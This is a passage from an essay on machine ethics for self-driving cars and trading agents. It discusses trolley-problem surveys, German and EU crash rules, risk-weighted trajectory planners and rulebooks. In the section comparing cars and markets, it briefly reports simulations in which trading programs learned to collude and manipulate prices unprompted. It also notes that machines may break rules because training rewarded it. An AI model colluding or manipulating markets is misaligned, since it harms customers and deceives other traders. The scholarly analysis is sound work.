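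It is also unclear how much ethical reasoning would help in a situation nobody foresaw. General principles cover more cases than specific rules. "Don't endanger people to save a few seconds" applies to a mattress on the motorway even if no engineer planned for one. But a machine may misapply a general principle, like the smart home that would not turn on the lights during a fire. Ethical reasoning also depends on the same sensors and predictions as the rest of the software, so a principle about cyclists won't help if the car has mistaken a cyclist for a road sign.

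Some advocates of moral machines argue both that robots are becoming too unpredictable for fixed rules and that moral reasoning would help the public trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also say it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted. Formosa and Ryan reply that there are two kinds of trust. People trust a car to start in the morning because it is reliable, but they trust a friend because they understand why she acts as she does. A machine with moral principles could earn the second kind, though Formosa and Ryan accept that it might lose some of the first. For example, an ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, whereas one with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child.

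In traffic, a car's reliability is usually more important than its reasons. A driver who meets a car on a narrow road has about a second to decide whether it will stay in its lane, and its reasons don't help her do that.

### Norms that conflict

Formosa and Ryan identify three kinds of case in which designing a machine only for safety is not enough. In the first, people come to harm because the machine does nothing, as when a robot leaves someone to drown in a river. In the second, one person's safety conflicts with another's. In the third, safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. A robot designed only for safety might keep insisting that the patient take it, but an experimental system called EthEl weighs the possible harm against the patient's right to decide.

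In ordinary driving, one person's safety can conflict with another's, as the cyclist example shows. In trading, the conflict is more often between duties to different people. A broker selling a large holding owes the client a good price, and usually gets a better one by concealing how many shares are left to sell. But the broker also owes other traders some honesty, and at some point concealment becomes deception.

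Yampolskiy objects that ethical norms are not universal, so no one could choose a "correct" code that satisfies all of humanity. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree about a great deal and make moral decisions all the time without waiting for agreement on the rest. A stronger answer is that fixed safety limits do not avoid the problem. The engineers who set the weights for the cyclist's street favoured one person's safety over another's, whatever numbers they chose. Telling the car to obey the law is not enough either, because obeying one rule may mean breaking another.

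Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more worried about particular cases. They imagine a car that won't start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath, and a woman who has had a few drinks and needs the car to escape a violent partner. They take this as evidence that it is often unclear what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with this fixed rule cannot even consider the woman's situation, and they doubt that it is better than a car that can.

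If a car makes exceptions for emergencies, drunk people who want to drive home will claim to have one. A fixed rule is harder to manipulate, which matters even more in a market, where other traders make money by fooling the program. Still, the conflict between norms is the best reason to give a machine more than a list of prohibitions. Kuipers's advice to slow down and brake is enough for most emergencies, but it doesn't cover how to divide small risks between people on an ordinary street.

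### Who should do the reasoning

Even if the norms conflict and nobody can step in, designers could settle the matter beforehand by choosing a principle, asking the public about it and writing it into the software. Formosa and Ryan reject the view that safe machines are enough, but their simplest example of a moral machine comes close to a machine designed this way. When their example car cannot avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with the fewest, because that would maximise total happiness. They call this car simplistic and think engineers could probably already build a version of it.

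In this example the designers have done all the moral thinking, leaving the car only to count. The car has a single norm and cannot resolve conflicts with other norms, so it fails the four-part test for explicit ethical reasoning. If Formosa and Ryan consider such a car sufficient, their conclusion is compatible with the view that designers should do the reasoning.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists who responded to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, apply the term "artificial moral agent" to implicitly ethical machines as well as explicitly ethical ones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that when a company calls its robot moral, it invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. They want a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to give academics time to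 study the issues. Their worry about deception makes sense for a robot that looks after elderly people, but it has little bearing on a trading program.

The substantive disagreement is about how much discretion to give the machine, and critics see several dangers in giving it a lot. Yampolskiy warns that people who give up moral oversight won't be able to get it back, and that nobody can punish a machine for a wrong decision. He has very powerful systems in mind, and the warning seems exaggerated for a fleet of taxis whose owner can withdraw the software. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people who hand their moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, but answer that people would still have plenty of other moral decisions to practise on. Few drivers have any skill at making moral decisions in a split-second crash, so they have little to lose.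 It would be more serious if a trading firm's staff stopped asking whether a strategy is honest.

A more immediate danger is that a machine allowed to break rules for good reasons may also break them when it shouldn't, because it has misread the scene or because its training rewarded the violation. Designers can reduce that danger by setting the norms and their order of priority themselves, and leaving the machine to work out how they apply in each case. The uncrewed aircraft that ranks harm to people above harm to property works this way. This is a limited form of explicit ethical reasoning, and the four premises support it better than letting a machine choose its own values.

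### Whether one argument fits both cars and markets

Even the modest conclusion is easier to defend for cars than for trading agents, partly because a death can't be undone, while a court can order a trader to repay money. The firm that made the mistake may also be the one that bears the loss. When faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of bad orders in 2012, the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, and Kumar notes that the damage was confined to Knight. Larger trading failures could spread to people's pensions and jobs, so the difference between cars and trading agents is one of degree.

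A trading agent can also usually send no order if every order it is considering would break a rule, so a pre-trade gate with no method for resolving conflicts is often good enough. A moving car doesn't have this option, because stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous. Inaction can do harm in markets too, since other traders may find nobody to trade with if all the market makers withdraw together, but a single agent seldom has to choose between two wrongs within half a second.

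Victims are harder to identify in markets than on the road. When a car endangers a cyclist, its software already has the cyclist's position and speed. If a spoofing agent makes buyers pay one cent too much on 50,000 shares, they lose $500 together, but someone who bought 100 shares loses only $1 and will probably never find out. An agent that scored its options by the harm to each person would therefore register almost no harm. A norm against deception would rule out spoofing however small the individual losses were. The way a car weighs risks is therefore a poor model for a trading agent.

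The largest difference is in people's interests. Road users may disagree about who should give way, but they all want to avoid a collision, so Kuipers's account of trust fits them well. It is hard to imagine anyone defending cars that signal falsely. A buyer and a seller both benefit from a trade, but every extra cent for one comes from the other. They are entitled to keep some secrets from each other, though people disagree about how far that entitlement extends. In *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016) criticise the trend towards prohibiting deception. They argue that almost any regulation beyond the most basic tends to create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because they feel protected, and to widen the gaps in what traders know.

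The handbook chapter *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* proposes market effectiveness as the ethical goal for automated trading, and predicts that trading programs will evolve to promote it if regulators do not interfere too much. Goldstein's simulations are evidence against that prediction, since the programs learned to collude and manipulate prices without being told to. The simulations also complicate the advice to build machines that cooperate. Kuipers judges cooperation by its effect on society as a whole, but a trading agent deals mainly with other traders, and when competing traders cooperate on prices, they do so at their customers' expense.

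## Dividing danger between people on the road

Early debate about the ethics of driverless cars concentrated on unavoidable crashes. For example, a car's brakes fail, and it must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Such cases resemble the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers turned these cases into surveys to find out what the public would accept.

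### Surveys about unavoidable crashes

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US participants. *Science* published the results in 2016. In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and averaged only 23 percent when it would save one.

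Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding in it with a family member, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise casualties and their own to protect them. Governments often solve such dilemmas with a rule for everybody, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. A law that forced cars to minimise casualties might therefore lead to more deaths, if it delayed the switch to safer vehicles.

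The respondents were paid 25 cents each to answer questions about a product that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The choice has also changed. Someone who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose between a model that would sacrifice its passengers and one that would protect them, and probably doesn't know which kind has arrived.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a far larger study, used a website to show visitors 13 unavoidable crashes and asked them to choose between two outcomes for each. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

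The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed the chance that visitors would spare a character, averaging over the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and young people over old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for elderly ones. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletic people and executives.

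The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included Latin American countries and France. Participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

The site's visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, although the differences between countries correlated with known cultural differences. The bigger problem is that the site told visitors who everyone was and who would certainly die, which is information a car doesn't have.

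### How real crashes differ from trolley cases

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a driverless car with five passengers facing a heavy truck that has left its lane and is coming straight at them. The car can escape only by driving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Unlike in a trolley case, the outcomes are uncertain. The car can only estimate the truck's speed and weight, and the truck driver may steer back or brake half a second before the impact. The road may be slippery, and the pedestrian may jump clear. Someone who would never accept the pedestrian's certain death might accept a 1 percent chance of it to save five people, and trolley cases don't help decide which probabilities in between are acceptable.

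Nyholm and Smids also point out that the person at the tram switch decides alone, in seconds, from two or three facts. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and ordinary citizens can set a car's priorities together, long before any crash. They can consider whatever seems relevant, including who created the danger and who will be held responsible for the result, which trolley cases leave out by design.

Kuipers advises avoiding such dilemmas by slowing down early. He bases this on what *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* calls counterfactual thinking, which means going back over a bad outcome to find the earlier action that would have prevented it. He adds that a car that picked a group of people to kill would be harming them deliberately, even if it did so to save others, and that the public would trust such cars less.

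*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics* goes further and argues that a car's best emergency stop is the optimal response to all such dilemmas. Physics gives this some support, because a tyre has limited grip and any grip used for turning is unavailable for braking. A car that swerves will therefore generally hit things faster than one that brakes in a straight line. But stopping works less well against the truck, which keeps coming after the car has stopped.

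In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including that such crashes won't happen and that the cases raise the wrong question. Trolley cases are useful for testing principles even if cars rarely face them, because if a principle gives a monstrous answer when deaths are certain, there is reason to distrust it when they are merely possible. But an engineer can't use them to work out how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

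### What the law says about personal characteristics

Germany was the first country to give official guidance on these crashes. Awad and colleagues describe two of the rules its ethics commission proposed in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

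These were only guidelines, but in 2021 Germany added section 1e to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The section requires an autonomous vehicle to have a crash-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what each option would damage, with human life as the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weight their lives by personal characteristics.

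The EU adopted a similar rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the driving system may not weight people by personal characteristics. The system should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are, and it must not put protecting people inside the vehicle above protecting those outside it, which rules out the car that most of Bonnefon's participants would have preferred to buy. Neither the German nor the EU provision specifies whether five lives outweigh one.

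The German rule has roots in constitutional law. *Tod durch Algorithmus* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019), a study of how to regulate these dilemmas, starts from the principles that nobody may be reduced to a mere means and that all people have equal worth. If the state lets algorithms decide who lives and who dies, people could think it approves of valuing some lives above others.

The ban clashes with the public's wish to spare the young. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they don't think policymakers have to follow the survey. One good reason not to follow it is that respondents also preferred sparing executives over homeless people, and a car that ranked pedestrians by apparent status would be hard to defend to the people it ranked low.

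Age is a harder case, because it also affects how likely people are to survive a crash. A planner that accounted for this would rate an elderly pedestrian as in more danger than a young one at the same distance, and would leave the elderly one more room. Its injury predictions would be more accurate, but it would also be weighting people by age, favoring the old when the public prefers to favor the young. Most designers avoid the issue by leaving age out.

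### Measuring risk in ordinary traffic

All drivers shift risk between road users on every journey, though few ever have to choose whom to hit. A car that moves half a metre towards the centre line gives a cyclist more room and an oncoming driver less. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that makes these shifts according to stated principles. As in the cost function described earlier, risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause.

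The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain the prediction is. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, which Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to US crash records using the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass)

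Suppose a 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The closing speed is 32 km/h. The crash changes the cyclist's speed by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 1.5 km/h, a ratio of 20 to 1. The model uses an S-shaped curve to convert the change in speed into harm, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for cyclists and pedestrians, who have no metal around them. It also accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit. It does not include property damage, and it deliberately leaves out age and sex.

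The risk to each road user changes from moment to moment along a trajectory. The planner uses the highest value because the risks at different moments aren't independent, and adding them would count the same possible crash several times.

### A planner with five principles

The planner generates many candidate trajectories and calculates the risk that each imposes on every road user. It then scores them with a cost function that includes these four principles:

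- **Total risk:** add up everyone's risk and divide by the number of road users, so (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. Lower is better.
- **Equal treatment:** take the difference in risk between every pair of road users, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, and average the differences. This penalises a plan that loads most of the danger onto one person.
- **Protection of the worst-off:** find the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, and raise it to a power γ of at least 1. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare.
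- **Responsibility:** discount the risk to people who helped to create the danger. Each road user gets a number rᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, and the planner removes that share of their risk from the total.

Designers give each of the first three principles a weight, and the responsibility discount has the same weight as total risk. The fifth principle instead sets a ceiling on acceptable risk. A trajectory that exceeds the ceiling is invalid, and the planner may choose it only if no valid trajectory exists. The planner also considers comfort and travel time when there are valid trajectories, but otherwise it considers only risk.

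Responsibility is the most delicate of the five. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The planner works out where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule, and treats a person as partly responsible for a possible collision outside that area. Drivers also get a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, however they drive. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the street to escape an attacker.

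As printed, the formula for the discount adds up the discounted risks without dividing by the number of road users. In a scene with three road users, anyone with a responsibility of more than a third would count negatively, and the planner would score better by putting that person in more danger. The accompanying text makes clear that Geisslinger and colleagues intended the opposite, so a division is presumably missing, a mistake that would be easy to overlook in a real car.

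### Overtaking a cyclist

An invented example shows how the principles can disagree. A car with one passenger is behind a cyclist on a street where it may legally cross the centre line, and another car is approaching in the distance. The numbers are risks in arbitrary units and are separate from those in the earlier cyclist example.

| Option | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Average difference | Highest |
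|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |

If the car has to pass, minimising total risk favours the close pass, which has a total risk of 8, compared with 9 for the wide pass. The cyclist bears three quarters of the risk in the close pass. Protecting the person at highest risk and treating people equally both favour the wide pass.

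Total risk and highest risk are both lower if the car waits than if it makes either pass. A car that followed only the principle of equal treatment would still take the wide pass, because everyone's risk is then the same, even though all three people would be safer if it waited. Philosophers call this problem, that pursuing equality alone can mean making everybody worse off, the levelling-down objection. It is a good reason never to use equal treatment as the only principle.

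Since waiting is so much safer, the only reason to pass is to save time. Suppose waiting takes ten seconds, and each second adds a fixed penalty to the score. A planner that counts only average risk scores the close pass at 2.67 and waiting at 0.67 plus the delay penalty. It waits if the penalty is less than 0.2 units per second and otherwise passes close. A planner that gives equal weight to average risk, average difference and highest risk scores the wide pass at 6, the close pass at 12 and waiting at 2.33 plus the delay penalty. It waits if the penalty is less than about 0.37 units per second and otherwise passes wide. At 0.3 units per second, the first planner passes close to the cyclist and the second waits behind.

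The weight designers give to delay therefore determines whether the car passes, and the principles determine how it passes. A ceiling on each person's risk can override that weight. A ceiling of 5 rules out the close pass, and a ceiling of 2 makes the car wait however much its designers value time. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their own ceiling with a car that stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would be too risky.

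Small changes to the scene can reverse the result. If the cyclist has broken a rule and the planner counts only half their risk, the total falls from 8 to 5 for the close pass but only from 9 to 7.5 for the wide one. If instead the car has no passenger, as is often the case with driverless taxis, the totals are 7 for the close pass and 6 for the wide one, so minimising total risk now favours the wide pass.

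Averaging also makes a person's protection depend on how many others are nearby. Suppose seven pedestrians are standing on the pavement, in no danger from any of the three options. The planner now divides by ten road users instead of three, which reduces the average for the close pass to 0.8 and for waiting to 0.2. The weight on delay has not changed, so a planner that weighs only average risk against delay will pass close once each second of delay counts for more than 0.06 units. The cyclist is in as much danger as before but is now less protected. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the same weights will work on empty and crowded streets, but the division makes each person's danger count for less against the car's travel time.

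The table also simplifies the worst-off principle by using risk, whereas the actual planner uses harm and ignores probability. Both ways of passing could end in a head-on crash, so the worst possible harm may be about the same for each. The principle might then not favour the wide pass, although it would still favour driving more slowly.

### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally, the selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

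The comparison covers the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the other values were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own cars to about the same risk, but the ethical planner exposed other road users to clearly less, especially cyclists and pedestrians. Those two groups still faced more risk than people in cars because collisions injure them more badly.

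The simulated crashes broadly matched the risk estimates, but harm to cyclists and pedestrians was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. That may be right, but it means the best evidence for the ethical planner comes from the risk estimates it was designed to minimise.

The planner also assesses every risk from its own position. In their February 2026 study, Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise it for ignoring two kinds of asymmetry. A collision may hurt one party more than the other, and road users know different things about each other. The first criticism seems unfair, since the harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values. The second is sound, because a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver, who may not know the car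 is there.

### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users. The first uses the car's uncertainty about what the other person will do, and the second uses the other person's estimated uncertainty about what the car will do. An egoistic planner minimises only the first, an altruistic planner only the second, and a collective planner the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner slightly increased the risk to its own car and greatly reduced the risk to others.

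The altruistic planner performed worst. It put its own car in considerable danger, and other road users were not consistently much safer than with the collective planner. It was also slower at T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 simulated scenarios, covering 2 to 11 percent less distance than the egoistic planner. The collective planner, which counted its own car's risk as well as the risk to others, covered only about 1 percent less.

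The collective planner also adapted to how predictable it was to other drivers. In one scenario where it had to merge into a line of vehicles, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less certain. Considerate human drivers do much the same, and no rule about minimum distances would have produced this behavior.

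However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because methods for predicting how other people see a car are still at an early stage. On a real street, the car would have to estimate whether a driver had noticed it. If the estimate was wrong, the car could force its way into a gap in front of a driver who had not seen it.

### Learning to limit risk

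These planners calculate risk while they drive. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead used reinforcement learning so that the car would learn cautious habits in advance. Their program, EthicAR, gets a reward for making progress at a steady speed and reaching its destination, but it must also keep a separate measure of risk below a fixed limit. The measure combines total risk, equal treatment and protection of the worst-off, using formulas from Geisslinger and colleagues.

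Keeping risk separate is meant to stop the program from trading danger for speed at a fixed rate. During training, a penalty on risk rises when the program exceeds the limit and falls when it is well below it. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so training also replays them more often than other moments.

Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in US cities, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were as follows:

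| Version | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program with no risk measure | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only its own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting everyone's risk reduced the danger to others by 82 percent compared with the standard program. The selfish version achieved most of that reduction too, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. The difference between the two versions is small compared with the variation between scenarios, but the version that counts everyone's risk was safer for others at all three limits Li and Okhrin tried. Their finding that counting others' risk also makes the car itself safer is less certain, because at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to itself.

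In one test scenario, which closely resembles the invented example, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of traffic in the opposite lane. The standard program tried to overtake and left the cyclist an uncomfortably small gap. Two simplified versions of EthicAR also made risky attempts to pass, although both had a risk limit. The full version stayed behind the cyclist. Li and Okhrin selected this scenario for illustration, so it shows that the full version can hold back, but not how often it does.

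Adding the risk measure to the reward as an ordinary penalty reduced risk to others from 0.398 to about 0.16, by almost the same amount whether the penalty covered everyone or only the car itself. A separate limit seems to work better, but only when combined with the other training methods. One simplified version with a limit still put others at more risk when it counted risk to everyone than when it counted only risk to the car.

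All of these programs used the same basic reward, and its numbers involve ethical choices. A program gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Driving into an empty field therefore carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. Li and Okhrin chose the numbers to make training work and presumably don't believe the two are equally bad. As with other learned strategies, these numbers are not visible in the finished program.

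### Who should set the weights

Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that it is currently mostly the designers of driverless cars who balance safety, efficiency and ethics. Bonnefon and colleagues name two other candidates for this role, car buyers and the government.

Buyers are the worst choice to decide how cars divide danger. Surveys suggest that they would protect themselves, and cyclists would have no say. Nyholm and Smids add that cars with different priorities would be harder to coordinate, which would make everyone less safe. Even letting owners choose would require the agreement of everyone else on the road.

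Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users to set the weights, and they plan to begin by studying what individual users prefer. They also think different countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. It is hard to see how to ask people about the weights, though consensus is an attractive idea. People can say whether a car should spare a child, but hardly anyone has an opinion on whether a second of delay is worth 0.2 or 0.37 units of risk, and the answer might change with the wording.

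Showing people the behaviour would be easier than showing them the numbers. A regulator could film the same car overtaking the same cyclist under several settings, and ask cyclists, drivers and passengers which they would accept. Engineers would then have to find weights that produced the accepted behaviour, and test them on crowded streets, with empty cars and with cyclists who break the rules, because the calculation can go wrong in these cases.

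Governments already make trade-offs of this kind. A government that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h in a town accepts some deaths that a limit of 30 would prevent, in return for faster journeys. Geisslinger and colleagues note that UN guidance forbids automated vehicles to cause any "non-tolerable risk", which sets a ceiling but doesn't give a number for it. Governments are the natural choice to set the number, because a ceiling protects people who have no contract with the company and applies however much the company values its time.

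Below the ceiling, the company would still decide how much weight the car gives to delay against danger, and it has a financial interest in that choice. A taxi earns nothing extra for waiting ten seconds behind a cyclist, and a fleet may do this thousands of times a day. The rule against weighing personal characteristics does not protect the cyclist, because a car can treat all cyclists alike and still pass them too closely.

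## Traffic rules, and when a car may break them

Traffic law limits what a company can do with its weights. If driverless cars always obeyed a good highway code, a cyclist's safety would depend less on how much a taxi company values saving ten seconds. But legislators write traffic rules for people, who fill the gaps with common sense, so a program that follows the text exactly will sometimes do something foolish or dangerous.

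### Why a highway code is hard to program

Some rules are vague. Under Britain's *Highway Code*, drivers should be able to stop "well within" the distance they can see to be clear, and engineers have to decide how many metres that means. Other rules have unwritten exceptions. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) mention a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. That driver also faces two conflicting rules, one about making way and one about staying off the pavement.

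Copying human drivers doesn't solve the problem of when a car may break traffic rules. Many people roll through a stop sign when the junction is empty. Tesla released driver-assistance software that did the same, and had to disable the feature through a recall in 2022.

Legislators can write more of the exceptions into law. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less, if this is necessary and the road is clear. Somebody still has to decide what counts as necessary. A van waiting at a red light and a van parked for a delivery are both stationary, and a car that can't tell them apart will either overtake the queue at the lights or sit behind the parked van.

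### Stuck behind a van

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a parked delivery van on a street with a solid centre line, where the law forbids crossing the line even to pass a stopped vehicle. The opposite lane is empty. Most drivers would wait a little, check the road and go round.

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2015) describes two ways to build a rule into a planner. A hard constraint must be satisfied by every trajectory, so the planner discards any that break the rule. A weighted cost only adds a penalty for breaking it. Gerdes and Thornton connect constraints with duty-based ethics, in which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and costs with consequentialism.

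If traffic rules are a hard constraint, a car behind a stopped van stays there until the van leaves, even if that takes an hour. The car hits nobody, but drivers behind it will start to overtake both vehicles, with a worse view of the road than the car had.

With a weighted cost, the car may go around the van, but when it does so can depend on how far ahead its planner looks, a setting that has nothing to do with ethics. The first cyclist example used weights of 3 for breaking a rule and 0.5 for each second of delay. With those weights, and if waiting and passing are equally safe, a planner that looks four seconds ahead scores waiting at 2 and crossing at 3, so it waits. It gets the same result each time it repeats the comparison, so it never passes. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead scores waiting at 4 and crosses immediately, even if the van's driver is already back in her seat.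 To make the car wait a while and then pass, as a human driver would, engineers would have to add a penalty that grows with the time it has already waited.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules instead of weighting them. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, and some rules take priority over others. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. The uncrewed aircraft described earlier works in a similar way, but a rulebook also measures the size of each violation.

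A simple ranking of goals works badly when a van blocks the lane. If staying behind the line ranks above making progress, the car never passes the van, because no delay can justify crossing the line by even a centimetre. If progress ranks higher, the car crosses the line even to save one second.

Designers can get round this by putting a threshold inside a rule. Suppose the top rule requires a metre of clearance from the van, in case someone steps out from behind it. The second forbids blocking the lane for more than 20 seconds, and the third forbids crossing the line. After 21 seconds, the options look like this:

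| Option | Clearance missing (metres) | Time beyond the limit (seconds) | Distance over the line (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass close | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the first 20 seconds, waiting breaks no rule, so the car waits. After that, waiting breaks the second rule. Since passing close would break the top rule, the car passes wide, which breaks only the third. It crosses the line no further than it has to, because a wider path would break the third rule more without helping on the others. A rule against collisions, ranked above all three, would keep the car waiting if another vehicle were coming.

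This design passes the four-part test for explicit ethical reasoning, and anyone can read the order of priority. A regulator could fix the top of the ranking and leave manufacturers to complete it to suit local law and custom. However, the ranking gives sensible results only if its thresholds are sensible. In this example, falling one centimetre short of the required clearance would count as worse than blocking the street all afternoon. Censi and colleagues also allow designers to leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case the rulebook may not yield a single best option.

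### Supervision by human reasons

Another approach keeps the ordinary planner and adds a supervisor that detects when obeying the rules no longer makes sense to the people involved. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani et al., 2025) bases such a supervisor on the theory of meaningful human control, which holds that automated systems should respond to human reasons.

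They tested it with a slow cyclist instead of a parked van, on a narrow road where the car could not legally enter the oncoming lane. The supervisor keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people:

- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further once the car has spent a total of 5 seconds that close.
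- The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. In a driverless car, this would be the passenger's score.

Past each threshold, the score shrinks exponentially:

score = e^(−0.2 × excess)

The excess is the number of metres or seconds beyond the threshold. The cyclist's score is the product of two such numbers, one for distance and one for time. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers the planner to find a new route. The planner normally treats the wrong side of the road much like an obstacle, but during replanning it can temporarily reduce the penalty for driving there.

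In simulation, the car without a supervisor followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen to zero, and the cyclist's had also dropped. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path across the line, and the car overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached the goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, but all three scores recovered to 1.

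For the parked van, the formula would trigger a new plan after just under 12 seconds. The supervisor counts the time the car has already waited, so it avoids the weighted planner's endless postponement.

Choosing the numbers still involves an ethical judgement. Suryana and colleagues use the same constant, 0.2, for metres and seconds, so one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as one second of extra waiting lowers the driver's. On a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the wrong lane is 1.75 metres over the line. The policymaker's score would then be just above 0.70, too high to trigger a new plan. The constants can be adjusted, but these values make the law very easy to satisfy.

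The supervisor also doesn't choose the new path. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that its trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and that a threshold cannot capture how people judge oncoming traffic or a hidden dip in the road. The supervisor therefore fails the third part of the test, which requires a method for resolving conflicts.

Their companion paper gives each person a weight and compares four paths for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. In three, the car overtakes with a small, medium or large gap, and in the fourth it stays behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

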